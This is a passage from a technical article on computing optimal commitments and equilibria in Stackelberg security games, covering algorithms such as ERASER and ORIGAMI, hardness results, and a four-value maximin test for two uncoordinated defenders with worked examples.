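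The percentages probably overstate how often the exact failure would occur with real payoffs. A target can be a best response without being inducible only if the largest *u* is exactly zero, and adding any amount to the attacker's payoffs at that target changes *u* by the same amount. Exact zeros are therefore coincidences, and they were common in the experiments because all payoffs were drawn from the whole numbers between −5 and 5.

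The example is fragile in the same way. If the attacker's payoff from an unguarded target 2 were 2.1 instead of 2, target 2 would be strictly best for any *p* between about 0.474 and 0.524, and the defender could secure a payoff of about 52. If it were 1.9, target 2 would never be a best response, and the defender's best payoff would be 8.79. Nobody can estimate a terrorist's payoffs that precisely, so a defender should check the size of *u* and distrust a plan whose attacked target passes the test only narrowly.

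### Merging the programs

Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011), in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, combine the *T* programs into one. It has a variable *p*(*z*, *k*) for every pair of a schedule and a target, and these variables add up to one. Let *D*(*z*, *k*) and *G*(*z*, *k*) be the defender's and the attacker's payoffs when schedule *z* is running and the attacker strikes *k*. The defender has to

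maximize Σ_k Σ_z *p*(*z*, *k*) *D*(*z*, *k*), subject to

- Σ_z *p*(*z*, *k*) *G*(*z*, *j*) ≤ Σ_z *p*(*z*, *k*) *G*(*z*, *k*) for every pair of targets *k* and *j*,
- Σ_k Σ_z *p*(*z*, *k*) = 1, and *p*(*z*, *k*) ≥ 0 for every pair.

In effect, the defender draws a schedule *z* and a target *k* jointly at random, runs *z*, and recommends *k* to the attacker. The first constraint ensures that an attacker who hears the recommendation can't gain by attacking a different target.

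The defender never needs to recommend more than one target to the attacker, so the recommendation carries no information. Suppose a solution puts weight 0.3 on the block of pairs with target 1 and 0.7 on the block with target 2. Its payoff is a weighted average of the two blocks' payoffs per unit of weight. Moving all the weight to the block with the higher average, while keeping the proportions within that block, therefore can't lower the payoff. It also breaks no constraint, because each constraint on the attacker involves only one block and still holds when that block is scaled. With only block *k* in use, the program is identical to the separate program for candidate *k*. If that separate program is infeasible, every weight in block *k* must be zero.

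The merged program also gives a short proof of von Stengel and Zamir's result that committing gives the leader at least as high a payoff as any correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator privately recommends an action to each player, and nobody gains by disobeying. The linear program for the leader's best correlated equilibrium is the merged program with extra constraints that make the leader obey too, and removing those constraints can't lower the maximum.

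Conitzer and Korzhyk timed the merged program against the separate programs on many kinds of game in which each player had 50 options. The merged program was usually much faster, perhaps because the solver could discard weak candidates early, and it was slower only on random zero-sum games. Preliminary tests on larger games suggested that the separate programs might scale a little better, and Conitzer and Korzhyk suspect that this is because of memory. With 40 targets and a million schedules, the merged program has 40 million variables.

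Another approach leaves the choice of target to an integer programming solver. ERASER, an algorithm by Kiekintveld and colleagues, gives each target a variable *y*(*j*) that must be 0 or 1, with exactly one of them equal to 1. With *D* for the defender's payoff, *r* for the attacker's and *Z* for a very large constant, ERASER maximizes *D* subject to the following constraints for every target *j*:

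- *D* ≤ *a*(*j*) + *b*(*j*) *v*(*j*) + (1 − *y*(*j*)) *Z*,
- 0 ≤ *r* − [*g*(*j*) − *d*(*j*) *v*(*j*)] ≤ (1 − *y*(*j*)) *Z*.

For the target with *y*(*j*) = 1, the terms with *Z* disappear. *D* then can't exceed the defender's payoff at that target, and the target has to give the attacker the best available payoff, *r*. For every other target, *Z* is large enough that the upper bounds have no effect. There are still only *T* ways to set the *y*(*j*), so the search covers the same cases, but the solver may rule out several targets at once.

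ERASER handles interchangeable guards, each of whom can stand at any one target. It uses the compact model, which has one coverage variable per target.

### Growing the set of attacked targets

The defender doesn't need a linear program for guards like these. The subset rule holds automatically, so the defender only has to push the attacker's best payoff as low as possible without wasting coverage. ORIGAMI, also by Kiekintveld and colleagues, does this by starting with the target that is most attractive when unguarded and adding the others in order of attractiveness.

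Suppose three unguarded targets are worth 12, 6 and 3 to the attacker, a guarded target is worth nothing, and there is one guard. Coverage of ½ on the first target lowers its expected value to 6, equal to the second. Lowering both to 3 would take coverage of ¾ and ½, a total of 5/4, but one guard can supply only 1. The third target therefore gets no coverage, and the defender divides the remaining ½ between the first two in the ratio 1 to 2, which keeps their expected values equal. The final coverage is 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the attacker expects 4 from either of the first two targets.

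ORIGAMI also stops if some target reaches a coverage of 1, since the attacker's payoff there can't fall further. It assumes that more coverage helps the defender, but doesn't otherwise use the defender's payoffs. All the targets that could be worth attacking end up equally attractive to the attacker, who chooses among them in the defender's favour. Korzhyk and colleagues show that the best commitment for such guards is unique unless some fully guarded target still gives the attacker exactly the minimax value.

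ORIGAMI's running time grows with the square of the number of targets. Lerma, Kreinovich and Kiekintveld (2011), in *Linear-Time Resource Allocation in Security Games with Identical Fully Protective Resources*, found a faster way. If a guarded target is worth nothing to the attacker and *m* guards cover the *n* most attractive targets, the attacker's payoff at each of those targets is

*r* = (*n* − *m*) / (1/*g*(1) + 1/*g*(2) + … + 1/*g*(*n*)).

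In the example, *n* = 2 gives *r* = 1 / (1/12 + 1/6) = 4. This is below the second target's value of 6 and above the third's value of 3, so the defender should cover two targets. If *r* were below the next target's value, the defender would have to cover more targets, and if it were above the value of the last target covered, the defender would have to cover fewer.

Lerma and colleagues therefore split the undecided targets at their median value, calculate *r* for the upper half and settle half of them in one step. The total work is proportional to *T* + *T*/2 + *T*/4 + …, which is less than 2*T*. This linear-time version works only if guarded targets are worth nothing and either there is a single guard or no target is fully covered. Their general version takes time proportional to *T* log *T*. Neither version handles guards who patrol several targets on a tour.

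### Several attacker types, or several attacks

The defender may not know which type of attacker to expect. Suppose there are *n* types, each with its own payoffs and a known probability. They all see the same mixture, but each may prefer a different target, so the defender solves one linear program for each of the *T*ⁿ ways to assign a target to every type. Each program maximizes the defender's average payoff, subject to every type preferring its assigned target.

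An attacker who strikes *n* targets at once and adds up the payoffs causes a similar problem. The candidates are now sets of *n* targets, and the constraints say that every target in the set is worth at least as much to the attacker as every target outside it. For 40 targets, the number of programs grows like this:

| *n* | Programs for *n* attacker types | Programs for *n* simultaneous attacks |
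|---|---|---|
| **1** | 40 | 40 |
| **2** | 1,600 | 780 |
| **5** | 102,400,000 | 658,008 |
| **10** | about 10¹⁶ | 847,660,528 |

Korzhyk and colleagues have a small example with two attacks, three targets and one guard who can stand at any target:

| | Defender, guarded | Defender, unguarded | Attacker, guarded | Attacker, unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Target 1** | 0 | −2 | 5 | 6 |
| **Target 2** | −9 | −10 | 2 | 4 |
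| **Target 3** | 0 | −1 | 1 | 3 |

Of the three candidate pairs, {2, 3} is infeasible because target 1 is always worth more than either. For {1, 2}, the best plan is to keep the guard at target 1, and the two attacks together give the defender −10. For {1, 3}, target 2 needs coverage of at least ½ for the attacker to be willing to pass it over. The other half goes to target 1, which gives the defender a total of −2.

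The subset rule holds here, but the best commitment is no longer a Nash strategy. If the attacker can't see the patrols, guarding target 2 doesn't deter him. Target 1 is certain to be attacked, and a guard there gains the defender 2 instead of 1, so the guard should always be at target 1. Korzhyk and colleagues found such disagreements in a relatively large share of their random games with multiple attacks.

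Fast methods for large *n* are unlikely to exist. With several attacker types, the problem is NP-hard even if the defender can list every deployment, and Korzhyk and colleagues add that no good approximation guarantee is possible unless P = NP. In *Catcher-Evader Games* (2016), Li, Conitzer and Korzhyk prove that the problem remains strongly NP-hard, meaning hard even if all the payoffs are small numbers, when each guard protects a single target and each type strikes only once. For a single type with many attacks, they prove only weak NP-hardness, so methods that are fast when the numbers are small may still exist. If the attacker's payoffs don't add up across targets, the problem is NP-hard in general, as Clanin and Bhattacharya note in their review of earlier work.

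Patrols can make the problem hard even with one type and one attack, if the deployments are too numerous to list. *A Survey of Decision Making in Adversarial Games* (2022) tabulates results that Korzhyk and colleagues proved in 2010 under the subset rule:

| | Each guard protects one target | Schedules of two targets | Schedules of three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Interchangeable guards** | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard |
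| **Guards with different abilities** | polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The middle column covers air marshals who fly out and back. If marshals based in different cities can fly different tours, the problem is NP-hard even when the game is zero-sum.

If the defender can't commit and there are several types of attacker, the relevant solution is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, in which the defender and every type of attacker choose simultaneously and none can gain by changing strategy alone. In ordinary two-player games given as a full table of payoffs, finding a Nash equilibrium is believed to be harder than finding the best commitment. Here, finding the equilibrium seems to be easier. Li and colleagues have an algorithm that gradually increases the defender's resources while reassigning the attacks. It needed few iterations in their experiments, but they could not prove that the number of iterations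 is always polynomial. A similar and somewhat simpler algorithm, for an attacker of one known type who strikes several targets, does have a polynomial bound.

In October 2026, Conitzer still listed the question as open for the simplest version of the game, with interchangeable guards, one target per guard, one attack and an explicit list of types. A related question is whether it matters to the defender which equilibrium the attacker has in mind. Li and colleagues say they proved that the equilibria are interchangeable. In his note, Conitzer says only that this appears to be true of generic games, those without coincidences among the payoffs, and he credits the result to a 2026 manuscript by the AI model ChatGPT-6 Astra.

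## Two defenders: testing a target with four maximin values

When two forces such as local and federal police share a city, each must consider the other as well as the attacker, because one force's patrols may push the attack towards the place the other most wants to protect. The method of assuming a candidate target and testing it still works, but the candidate must now be acceptable to both defenders. Song and colleagues found that the test needs only four numbers, each the maximin coverage of one defender over one set of targets.

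### The model and its equilibrium

Both defenders commit at the same time, each choosing a coverage vector from its own attainable set. If they choose *v*₁ and *v*₂, target *j* has total coverage *v*₁(*j*) + *v*₂(*j*). The attacker sees the totals and attacks a target with the lowest total. This is the steering model, in which coverage affects only where the attack falls, so a defender's preference order over targets describes its aims completely. A defender that "prefers" a target wants the attack to fall there.

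A Nash-Stackelberg equilibrium consists of the two coverage vectors and a target *t* that meet two conditions:

- No target has lower total coverage than *t*.
- Neither defender can switch to another attainable vector, while the other defender's stays the same, and make every least-covered target one that it prefers to *t*.

The defenders are in a Nash equilibrium with each other, and the attacker follows them as in a Stackelberg game.

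Because of the word "every" in the second condition, a defender whose deviation leaves several targets tied for the lowest coverage must expect an attack on the one it likes least. But if several targets are tied in equilibrium, before any deviation, any of them can be *t*, as long as both defenders expect the attack there.

In a small example from Gan and colleagues, two defenders with one guard each protect two identical targets, A and B. Defender 1 wants the attack to fall on B, so it always guards A, and defender 2 wants it to fall on A, so it always guards B. Both targets therefore have coverage 1. If both defenders expect an attack on B, defender 1 has no reason to change. Defender 2 would have to make B better covered than A to move the attack to A, but its only guard is already at B and it has no coverage to withdraw from A. These coverage vectors with an attack on B are therefore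 an equilibrium, and by the same argument, so are the same vectors with an attack on A.

Suppose ties were instead broken in favour of the deviating defender. Defender 2 could then "deviate" to the coverage it already has and claim that the attack will move to A. Defender 1 could do the same and claim that the attack will move back. The game would have no equilibrium, because each defender can always make the target it would rather see attacked at least as attractive to the attacker as the other target, by guarding the other full-time.

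With a single defender, the favourable assumption is usually harmless, since the defender can break the tie by taking a little coverage off the target it wants struck. Gan, Elkind and Wooldridge (2018) explain in *Stackelberg Security Games with Multiple Uncoordinated Defenders* why this argument fails when there are several defenders. Each may take coverage off a different target, and the result can be far from an equilibrium, with some defenders able to gain a lot by changing their plans.

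### Earlier models with several defenders

The 2018 model has no schedules. Each defender has some number of guards, and each guard can stand at any one target. The defenders randomize independently, so their coverage combines through the product formula instead of a sum. For every target, each defender gets a higher payoff if an attack there fails than if it succeeds, so it also cares how well protected the attacked target is.

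In that model, defenders are pessimistic about the current plan as well as about deviations. The same problem then arises as in the inspection game: however little coverage a defender moves to break a tie, moving even less would be better. An exact equilibrium may therefore not exist, and Gan and colleagues prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-hard. But for every ε > 0, there is a plan from which no defender can gain more than ε by deviating. As ε shrinks, some of these plans converge to a limit that an algorithm can approximate in polynomial time.

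Their 2020 paper describes the limit directly, as a set of defender strategies together with an attacked target, and assumes pessimism only for deviations. Song and colleagues use the same form of definition. The journal version, *Defense coordination in security games* by Gan, Elkind and colleagues, proves that an equilibrium under its definition always exists and can be computed efficiently.

The 2018 existence proof treats protection as water in connected tanks, one for each target. The defenders take turns adding protection to the targets they most want to protect, and the common level rises or falls until the total equals exactly what they have. This works because the defenders can divide their guards among the targets in any proportion, which they can't do when a patrol has to cover several targets at once.

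Lou and Vorobeychik's *Equilibrium Analysis of Multi-Defender Security Games* studies defenders who each pay to protect their own targets. The attacker strikes a least-covered target and breaks ties at random. Suppose there are five defenders with one target each, a successful attack costs its owner 10, and full protection costs 4. If all five targets have the same coverage, any defender can pay slightly more and pass the attack to the others. Coverage therefore rises until every target has full protection. This costs the defenders 20 in total, but they would lose only 10 together if nobody protected anything.

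If protecting all of one's own targets costs more than a successful attack would, there is no equilibrium. At any common level below full protection, each defender has a reason to protect more than the other, but at full protection each would rather stop paying and accept the attack. This escalation doesn't arise in Song and colleagues' model, where defenders have a fixed force and pay nothing to use it, though an equilibrium may still not exist for another reason.

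### A game with no equilibrium under clearance

In this example, four neighbourhoods form a square, with 11 and 12 in the top row and 21 and 22 in the bottom row. Defender 1 patrols a whole row at a time, and defender 2 patrols a whole column. Defender 1 most prefers an attack on 22, then 11, then 12, then 21. Defender 2 has the reverse order. So defender 1 wants the attack on the diagonal, at 11 or 22, and defender 2 wants it off the diagonal.

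In the simplest version, a patrol gives coverage 1 to both neighbourhoods in its row or column and nothing to the others. Suppose defender 1 is in the bottom row and defender 2 in the right column. Neighbourhood 11 has no coverage, so the attack falls there. The defenders can then chase it around the square:

| Who moves | Row patrol | Column patrol | Total coverage of 11, 12, 21, 22 | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
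| **Start** | Bottom | Right | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 11 |
| **Defender 2** | Bottom | Left | 1, 0, 2, 1 | 12 |
| **Defender 1** | Top | Left | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 22 |
| **Defender 2** | Top | Right | 1, 2, 0, 1 | 21 |
| **Defender 1** | Bottom | Right | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 11 |

Each move improves the result for the defender who makes it, and the fourth move leads back to the start.

The defenders can also split their forces, so this cycle doesn't yet rule out an equilibrium. If both split evenly, every neighbourhood has a total coverage of 1, and the attacker might strike 11. Defender 2 would like to change this, but if it moves everything to the left column, 12 and 22 tie for the lowest coverage, and the tie goes against defender 2, so the attack falls on 22. If it moves everything to the right column, 11 and 21 tie, and the attack stays at 11. Any uneven split in between leaves one of the same two pairs tied.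 Defender 1 faces similar ties, so the even split is an equilibrium.

Song and colleagues remove it by changing the coverage slightly:

| | 11 | 12 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defender 1, top row** | 0.999 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Defender 1, bottom row** | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.999 |
| **Defender 2, left column** | 1 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| **Defender 2, right column** | 0.1 | 0.999 | 0 | 1 |

Let *p* be the weight that defender 1 puts on the top row. If defender 2 sends its whole force to the left column, the totals at 12 and 22 are

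0.1 + 0.9*p* and 1.099 − 0.999*p*,

while 11 and 21 both have more than 12. Neighbourhood 12 is strictly the least covered when *p* is below about 0.526. If defender 2 instead sends everything to the right column, the lowest totals are at 21 and 11, where they are

1 − 0.9*p* and 0.1 + 0.999*p*.

Now 21 is strictly the least covered when *p* is above about 0.474. Every value of *p* is below 0.526 or above 0.474, so defender 2 can move the attack off the diagonal whatever defender 1 does. Neither 11 nor 22 can therefore be attacked in an equilibrium. The game has the same structure with the defenders' roles exchanged, so defender 1 can always move an attack from 12 or 21 onto the diagonal, and those targets cannot be attacked in an equilibrium either.

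In the simplest version, the two ranges are *p* < ½ and *p* > ½, and the even split is an equilibrium because *p* = ½ is in neither range. The changed figures make the ranges overlap because the stray coverage of 0.1 is larger than the reduction of 0.001. If both figures were 0.001, the ranges would again meet at exactly ½ and the even split would remain an equilibrium. These details are easy to get wrong, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier version of their paper had an incorrect example.

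The deeper cause is clearance. Defender 1 would rather have the attack on target 11 than on target 12, but it can't cover 12 without also covering 11. Protecting 12 therefore also makes 11 less attractive to the attacker, which partly undoes Defender 1's effort to draw the attack there.

### What an equilibrium looks like under the subset rule

Under the subset rule, every equilibrium between two defenders reduces to a very simple form.

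For a candidate target *t*, let *P*₂(*t*) be the set of targets that defender 2 prefers to *t*. Let *R*₂(*t*) be the set of remaining targets, which are *t* and those that defender 2 likes less. Define *P*₁(*t*) and *R*₁(*t*) in the same way from defender 1's preferences. A deviation by defender 2 succeeds exactly when every target that is least covered afterwards is in *P*₂(*t*).

In any equilibrium where the attacker strikes *t*, defender 1 can withdraw all its coverage from *t* without breaking the equilibrium. Target *t* is still a least-covered target. Defender 1 has no new reason to deviate, because the results of its deviations depend only on defender 2's coverage, which hasn't changed. Defender 2 has no new reason either, because to move the attack it must raise *t*'s coverage above that of a target it would rather see attacked, which is harder without defender 1's help. Defender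 2 can then withdraw its own coverage from *t* for the same reasons, which leaves *t* with no coverage.

Next, let *h* be the lowest coverage that defender 1 gives to any target in *P*₂(*t*). Defender 1 cuts its coverage to exactly *h* at every target in *P*₂(*t*) and to zero everywhere else. (If *P*₂(*t*) is empty, defender 1 can withdraw everything.) This cut does not let defender 2 move the attack to a target in *P*₂(*t*). To do so, defender 2 would have to give every target in *R*₂(*t*) more than *h*, since defender 1 no longer covers those targets and every target in *P*₂(*t*) has at least *h*. But then defender 2 could have moved the attack before the cut by covering *R*₂(*t*) in the same way and putting nothing on *P*₂(*t*). The attack would have gone to a target in *P*₂(*t*) where the total was only *h*, so the original plan would not have been an equilibrium.

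The same cut works for defender 2. In the resulting equilibrium, nobody covers *t*. Each defender covers only the targets that the other prefers to *t*, and covers them all equally, which keeps the other from diverting the attack to one of them. Song and colleagues call this *t*-standard coverage.

In this form, each defender's coverage only has to deter the other defender. Song and colleagues prove that, for a given *t*, any standard coverage for defender 1 that deters defender 2 forms an equilibrium with any standard coverage for defender 2 that deters defender 1.

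### The four-value test

Blocking defender 2 means making the lowest coverage in *P*₂(*t*) high, which is what the maximin program does. Breaking through the block means lifting every target in *R*₂(*t*) above that level, which is another maximin problem, this time for defender 2. Write *M*₁ and *M*₂ for the two defenders' maximin coverage. Under the subset rule, *t* is the attacked target in some equilibrium if and only if

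*M*₁(*P*₂(*t*)) ≥ *M*₂(*R*₂(*t*)) and *M*₂(*P*₁(*t*)) ≥ *M*₁(*R*₁(*t*)).

To prove that the two inequalities are enough, suppose both hold. Let defender 1 give coverage *M*₁(*P*₂(*t*)) to each target in *P*₂(*t*) and nothing to the others. Let defender 2 give *M*₂(*P*₁(*t*)) to each target in *P*₁(*t*) and nothing to the others. A defender with an empty set to cover stays at home. Target *t* has no coverage, so an attack there is a best response.

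Suppose defender 2 deviates to any other attainable vector. By the definition of maximin coverage, that vector gives some target *m* in *R*₂(*t*) at most *M*₂(*R*₂(*t*)). Defender 1 doesn't cover *m*, so the total coverage of *m* is also at most *M*₂(*R*₂(*t*)). Every target in *P*₂(*t*) has coverage of at least *M*₁(*P*₂(*t*)), and *M*₁(*P*₂(*t*)) ≥ *M*₂(*R*₂(*t*)) by the first inequality. So no target in *P*₂(*t*) can have less coverage than *m*. At best, one of them ties with *m*, and the tie is broken against defender 2. By the same argument, the second inequality implies that defender 1 cannot gain by deviating.

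For the other direction, suppose the first inequality fails, so *M*₁(*P*₂(*t*)) < *M*₂(*R*₂(*t*)). Some target *j* in *P*₂(*t*) gets at most *M*₁(*P*₂(*t*)) from defender 1, whatever coverage defender 1 chooses. Defender 2 can then put *M*₂(*R*₂(*t*)) on every target in *R*₂(*t*) and nothing on *P*₂(*t*). This leaves *j* with less coverage than any target in *R*₂(*t*), so the attack moves to a target that defender 2 prefers to *t*. Defender 2 can do this against every choice by defender 1, in standard form or not, so *t* is not attacked in any equilibrium. If the second inequality fails, the same argument applies with the defenders' roles swapped.

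By convention, the maximin coverage of the empty set is +∞. If *t* is defender 2's favourite target, *P*₂(*t*) is empty, so the first inequality holds automatically. The right-hand sides are always finite, because *R*₁(*t*) and *R*₂(*t*) both contain *t*.

Each of the four values comes from one linear program that uses only one defender's schedules, so no program has to compare the two defenders' weights. The test compares the values after the programs have been solved. In the one-defender method, the program for a candidate target includes a constraint for every other target that might tempt the attacker.

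The test shows how the subset rule solves the problem with the square of four neighbourhoods. Suppose the candidate is 11. Defender 2 prefers 12 and 21 to it, and defender 1 can give each of them a coverage of 0.55 by splitting its force evenly between the rows. To overcome this, defender 2 has to cover both 11 and 22. Each of its patrols gives that pair a total of 1.1, so it can't give both more than 0.55, and the first inequality holds with equality. The second inequality also holds. The only target that defender 1 prefers to 11 is 22, and defender 2 can give 22 a coverage of 1, while defender 1 can give 11, 12 and 21 only about 0.53 each.

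In the resulting equilibrium, defender 1 contributes (0, 0.55, 0.55, 0) and defender 2 contributes (0, 0, 0, 1). Defender 1's patrols still pass through 11 and 22 but do nothing there. Under clearance, the same even split would also have put about 0.5 on both neighbourhoods, which was the help defender 2 needed to move the attack.

### A worked example

Suppose there are three targets. Defender 1 has the schedules (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2), and prefers an attack on target 1 to one on target 2, and one on target 2 to one on target 3. Defender 2 has the schedules (1, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 0) and the opposite preferences.

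If defender 1 puts weight *p* on its first schedule, its full coverage is (2*p*, 1, 2 − 2*p*). It can give 2 to target 1 or target 3 alone, but the most it can guarantee every target in a larger set is 1. If defender 2 puts weight *q* on its first schedule, its full coverage is (*q*, 2 − 2*q*, *q*). It can give 1 to target 1 or 2 to target 2, but to cover both, its best choice is *q* = 2/3, which gives each 2/3.

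| Candidate | Can defender 1 hold defender 2? | Can defender 2 hold defender 1? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Target 1** | *M*₁({2, 3}) = 1 ≥ *M*₂({1}) = 1 | *M*₂(∅) = +∞ ≥ *M*₁({1, 2, 3}) = 1 | passes |
| **Target 2** | *M*₁({3}) = 2 ≥ *M*₂({1, 2}) = 2/3 | *M*₂({1}) = 1 ≥ *M*₁({2, 3}) = 1 | passes |
| **Target 3** | *M*₁(∅) = +∞ ≥ *M*₂({1, 2, 3}) = 2/3 | *M*₂({1, 2}) = 2/3 < *M*₁({3}) = 2 | fails |

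For target 1, defender 1 contributes coverage (0, 1, 1) and defender 2 contributes nothing, so the total is (0, 1, 1). Defender 1 gets its preferred outcome. Defender 2 would prefer an attack on target 2 or 3, so it needs to raise the coverage of target 1 above that of one of them. It can add at most 1 to target 1, which ties it with target 2. The tie is broken against defender 2, so the attack stays on target 1.

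At target 2, defender 1 contributes (0, 0, 2) and defender 2 contributes (1, 0, 0), for a total of (1, 0, 2). Defender 1 would prefer an attack on target 1, where defender 2 provides coverage 1. To move the attack there, defender 1 would have to give targets 2 and 3 more than 1 each, but the most it can give both is exactly 1. If it sent everyone out on (0, 1, 2), the total would be (1, 1, 2), and the tie between targets 1 and 2 is broken against defender 1. Defender 2 would prefer an attack on target 3, but it would have to raise the coverage of targets 1 and 2 above 2, and it can't raise both above 2/3.

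In this second equilibrium, defender 1 has more force than it needs to deter defender 2. Any level on target 3 from 2/3 to 2 is enough, so a third of defender 1's force would do. The maximin program finds the strongest possible block, which may be stronger than necessary.

Target 3 fails because defender 1 can give it coverage of 2 by using (0, 1, 2) without covering target 2. Defender 2 can't give both target 1 and target 2 coverage above 2/3, so the attack moves to one of them, and defender 1 prefers an attack on either to one on target 3.

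Defender 1 prefers the equilibrium in which target 1 is attacked, and defender 2 prefers the one in which target 2 is attacked. The test gives no reason to expect one over the other. Gan and colleagues used their game with A and B to prove that negotiation can't always resolve this conflict. In that game, even if the defenders pool their guards and let a coordinator decide, no scheme can guarantee each of them a result as good as its own best equilibrium, since the attacker strikes only one target.

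### How strong the assumptions are

The strongest assumption is that payoffs don't depend on coverage. In the standard form, nobody protects the target that both defenders expect the attacker to strike, which makes sense only if protecting it would be useless. In the second equilibrium above, defender 1's patrols on (0, 1, 2) could have given target 2 a coverage of 0.99 with no extra resources, and it would still have been the least-covered target. A defender would want to provide that coverage if its officers had any chance of limiting the damage.

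A fixed preference order is a weaker assumption than this. Gan and colleagues call a defender's payoffs non-overlapping if the defender would rather see an attack on one target when it is unprotected than on another when it is protected. Suppose a city loses between 80 and 100 from an attack on the market, depending on how well the police have covered it, and between 10 and 20 from an attack on the warehouse district. The city then prefers an attack on the warehouse district whatever the coverage. But it still gains from covering that district, so it would want to depart from an equilibrium that leaves the district unpatrolled. In such a case, the four-value test is a good guide to the extent that where an attack happens matters much more than how well that target is protected.

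The test assumes additive coverage, but its proof never depends on adding two positive amounts of coverage. When a defender deviates, the other defender contributes nothing at the targets where the exact total matters. Elsewhere, the proof requires only that a second patrol doesn't reduce protection. The test therefore also holds for two defenders who patrol independently and whose coverage combines through the product formula, provided that each defender's own coverage is linear in its schedule weights. Song and colleagues leave non-additive coverage and coverage-dependent payoffs to future work.

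The rule against ties in the preference orders does little harm. A defender who is indifferent between attacks on targets 4 and 5 can rank them in either order. Any equilibrium under that ranking is also an equilibrium under the defender's real preferences, because any deviation that benefits the defender under the real preferences also does so under the ranking.

Exact ties in coverage are more troublesome. Both equilibria in the worked example depend on comparing 1 with 1. If defender 2's first schedule gave target 1 a coverage of 1.01 instead of 1, only target 2 would pass the test. At 0.99, only target 1 would pass. Even with the original figures, neither equilibrium would hold if the attacker chose at random between tied targets, as Lou and Vorobeychik assume. Defender 2 could deviate from the first by putting 1 on target 1, and the attacker would then sometimes attack a target that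 defender 2 prefers. Defender 1 could deviate from the second by using (0, 1, 2) in full.

Mutzari and colleagues raise a broader form of this objection to the earlier multi-defender models. Pessimistic defenders may each expect an attack on a different target, although the attacker can strike only one. The pessimism also applies only when targets are exactly tied, and defenders who have to infer the attacker's aims from incomplete data can't know whether the targets are tied. A single defender can plan for the worst case within the range of uncertainty, but several defenders may have no common worst case, because an error that hurts one can help another.

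Mutzari and colleagues instead assume an attacker who chooses targets with probabilities that change smoothly with the payoffs. Any target whose payoff is more than a small amount δ below the best gets a probability below some small ε. Exact ties then no longer matter, and they prove that there is always an approximate equilibrium that remains one after small changes to the game. In their model each guard protects a single target, so the result doesn't cover schedules.

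Defenders who do use schedules can at least check how far apart the four values are. In the version with 1.01, target 2 passes both comparisons, with 2 against 2/3 and 1.01 against 1. The first result would still hold if the coverage figures were substantially wrong, but an error of one per cent could eliminate the margin in the second.

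## How many linear programs the search over targets needs

Testing a candidate target requires four maximin values. Song and colleagues test the *T* targets one after another and stop at the first that passes, so their scan needs at most 4*T* values. Each value takes one linear program, except for two that are for the empty set and need none, so the scan solves at most 4*T* − 2 programs. Each program's size is polynomial in the numbers of schedules and targets, so the whole search runs in polynomial time.

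For 1,000 targets, the limit is still almost 4,000 programs. But the results for different targets are closely related, which explains why an equilibrium always exists and allows a much shorter search.

### Which targets pass

Target *t* passes the test if each defender can hold the other there. Defender 1 can hold defender 2 at *t* if

*M*₁(*P*₂(*t*)) ≥ *M*₂(*R*₂(*t*)),

where *P*₂(*t*) is again the set of targets that defender 2 prefers to *t*, and *R*₂(*t*) is the rest, including *t*.

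If the targets are listed in defender 2's order of preference, favourite first, each step down the list adds a target to *P*₂(*t*) and removes one from *R*₂(*t*). Adding a target to a set never raises its maximin coverage, so at each step the left side of the inequality never rises and the right side never falls. Therefore, if the inequality fails for one target, it fails for every target further down.

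Let *H*₂ be the set of targets at which defender 1 can hold defender 2. It is an initial segment of defender 2's order: if it contains a target, it also contains every target that defender 2 likes better. It always contains defender 2's favourite. By the same argument, the set *H*₁ of targets at which defender 2 can hold defender 1 is an initial segment of defender 1's order. The equilibrium targets are those in both sets.

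In the earlier example with two defenders and three targets, *H*₂ contains all three targets and *H*₁ = {1, 2}, so only targets 1 and 2 remain.

If defender 1's force grows, *M*₁ rises for every non-empty set, so the segment *H*₂ can only get longer and the segment *H*₁ can only get shorter. In the example, doubling defender 1's force lets it guarantee 2 instead of 1 to targets 2 and 3 together. Defender 2 can put only 1 on target 1, so it can no longer hold defender 1 at target 2, and the equilibrium that defender 2 preferred disappears.

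### Why an equilibrium always exists

Song and colleagues prove that *H*₁ and *H*₂ always have a target in common. If they did not, neither set could contain all the targets, because neither is empty.

1. Take the first target in defender 2's order that is not in *H*₂. The targets that defender 2 prefers to it are exactly those in *H*₂. Defender 1 can't hold defender 2 there, so *M*₁(*H*₂) is less than defender 2's maximin coverage of all the targets outside *H*₂.
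2. The targets outside *H*₂ include all of *H*₁. Defender 2 can guarantee a smaller set at least as much as a larger one, so *M*₁(*H*₂) < *M*₂(*H*₁).
3. The same argument with the defenders exchanged gives *M*₂(*H*₁) < *M*₁(*H*₂), which contradicts step 2.

The proof uses only one fact about patrols, that maximin coverage can't rise when a set grows, and this is also true under clearance. The subset rule matters because the four-value test depends on it. In the square of four neighbourhoods, where clearance left the game without an equilibrium, the subset rule gives *H*₂ = {21, 12, 11} and *H*₁ = {22, 11, 12}. The attack can therefore fall on 11 or 12 in equilibrium, but not on either defender's favourite.

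### Binary search

Song and colleagues use the initial segments to prove existence, but not in their scan. The segments also allow a shorter search, because each one is determined by its last target, which binary search can find.

A binary search over the targets, in defender 2's order, finds the end of *H*₂. Each step tests a target near the middle of the remaining range. If defender 1 can hold defender 2 there, the segment ends at that target or further down. Otherwise it ends higher up. Each test halves the number of possible endings, so ten tests are enough for 1,000 targets. Each test compares two maximin values, so *H*₂ takes at most 20 programs and *H*₁ at most another 20. Comparing *H*₁ with *H*₂ then gives every equilibrium target without further programs, whereas the scan gives only the first it reaches.

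Finding a single equilibrium takes half as many linear programs. The defenders can compute only *H*₂ and choose the target in it that defender 1 likes best. By the existence proof, some target is in both *H*₁ and *H*₂, and defender 1 likes the chosen target at least as much as that one. Since *H*₁ is an initial segment of defender 1's order, it also contains the chosen target.

| Targets | Full scan, at most | All equilibrium targets | One equilibrium target |
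|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| **40** | 158 | 24 | 12 |
| **1,000** | 3,998 | 40 | 20 |
| **1,000,000** | 3,999,998 | 80 | 40 |

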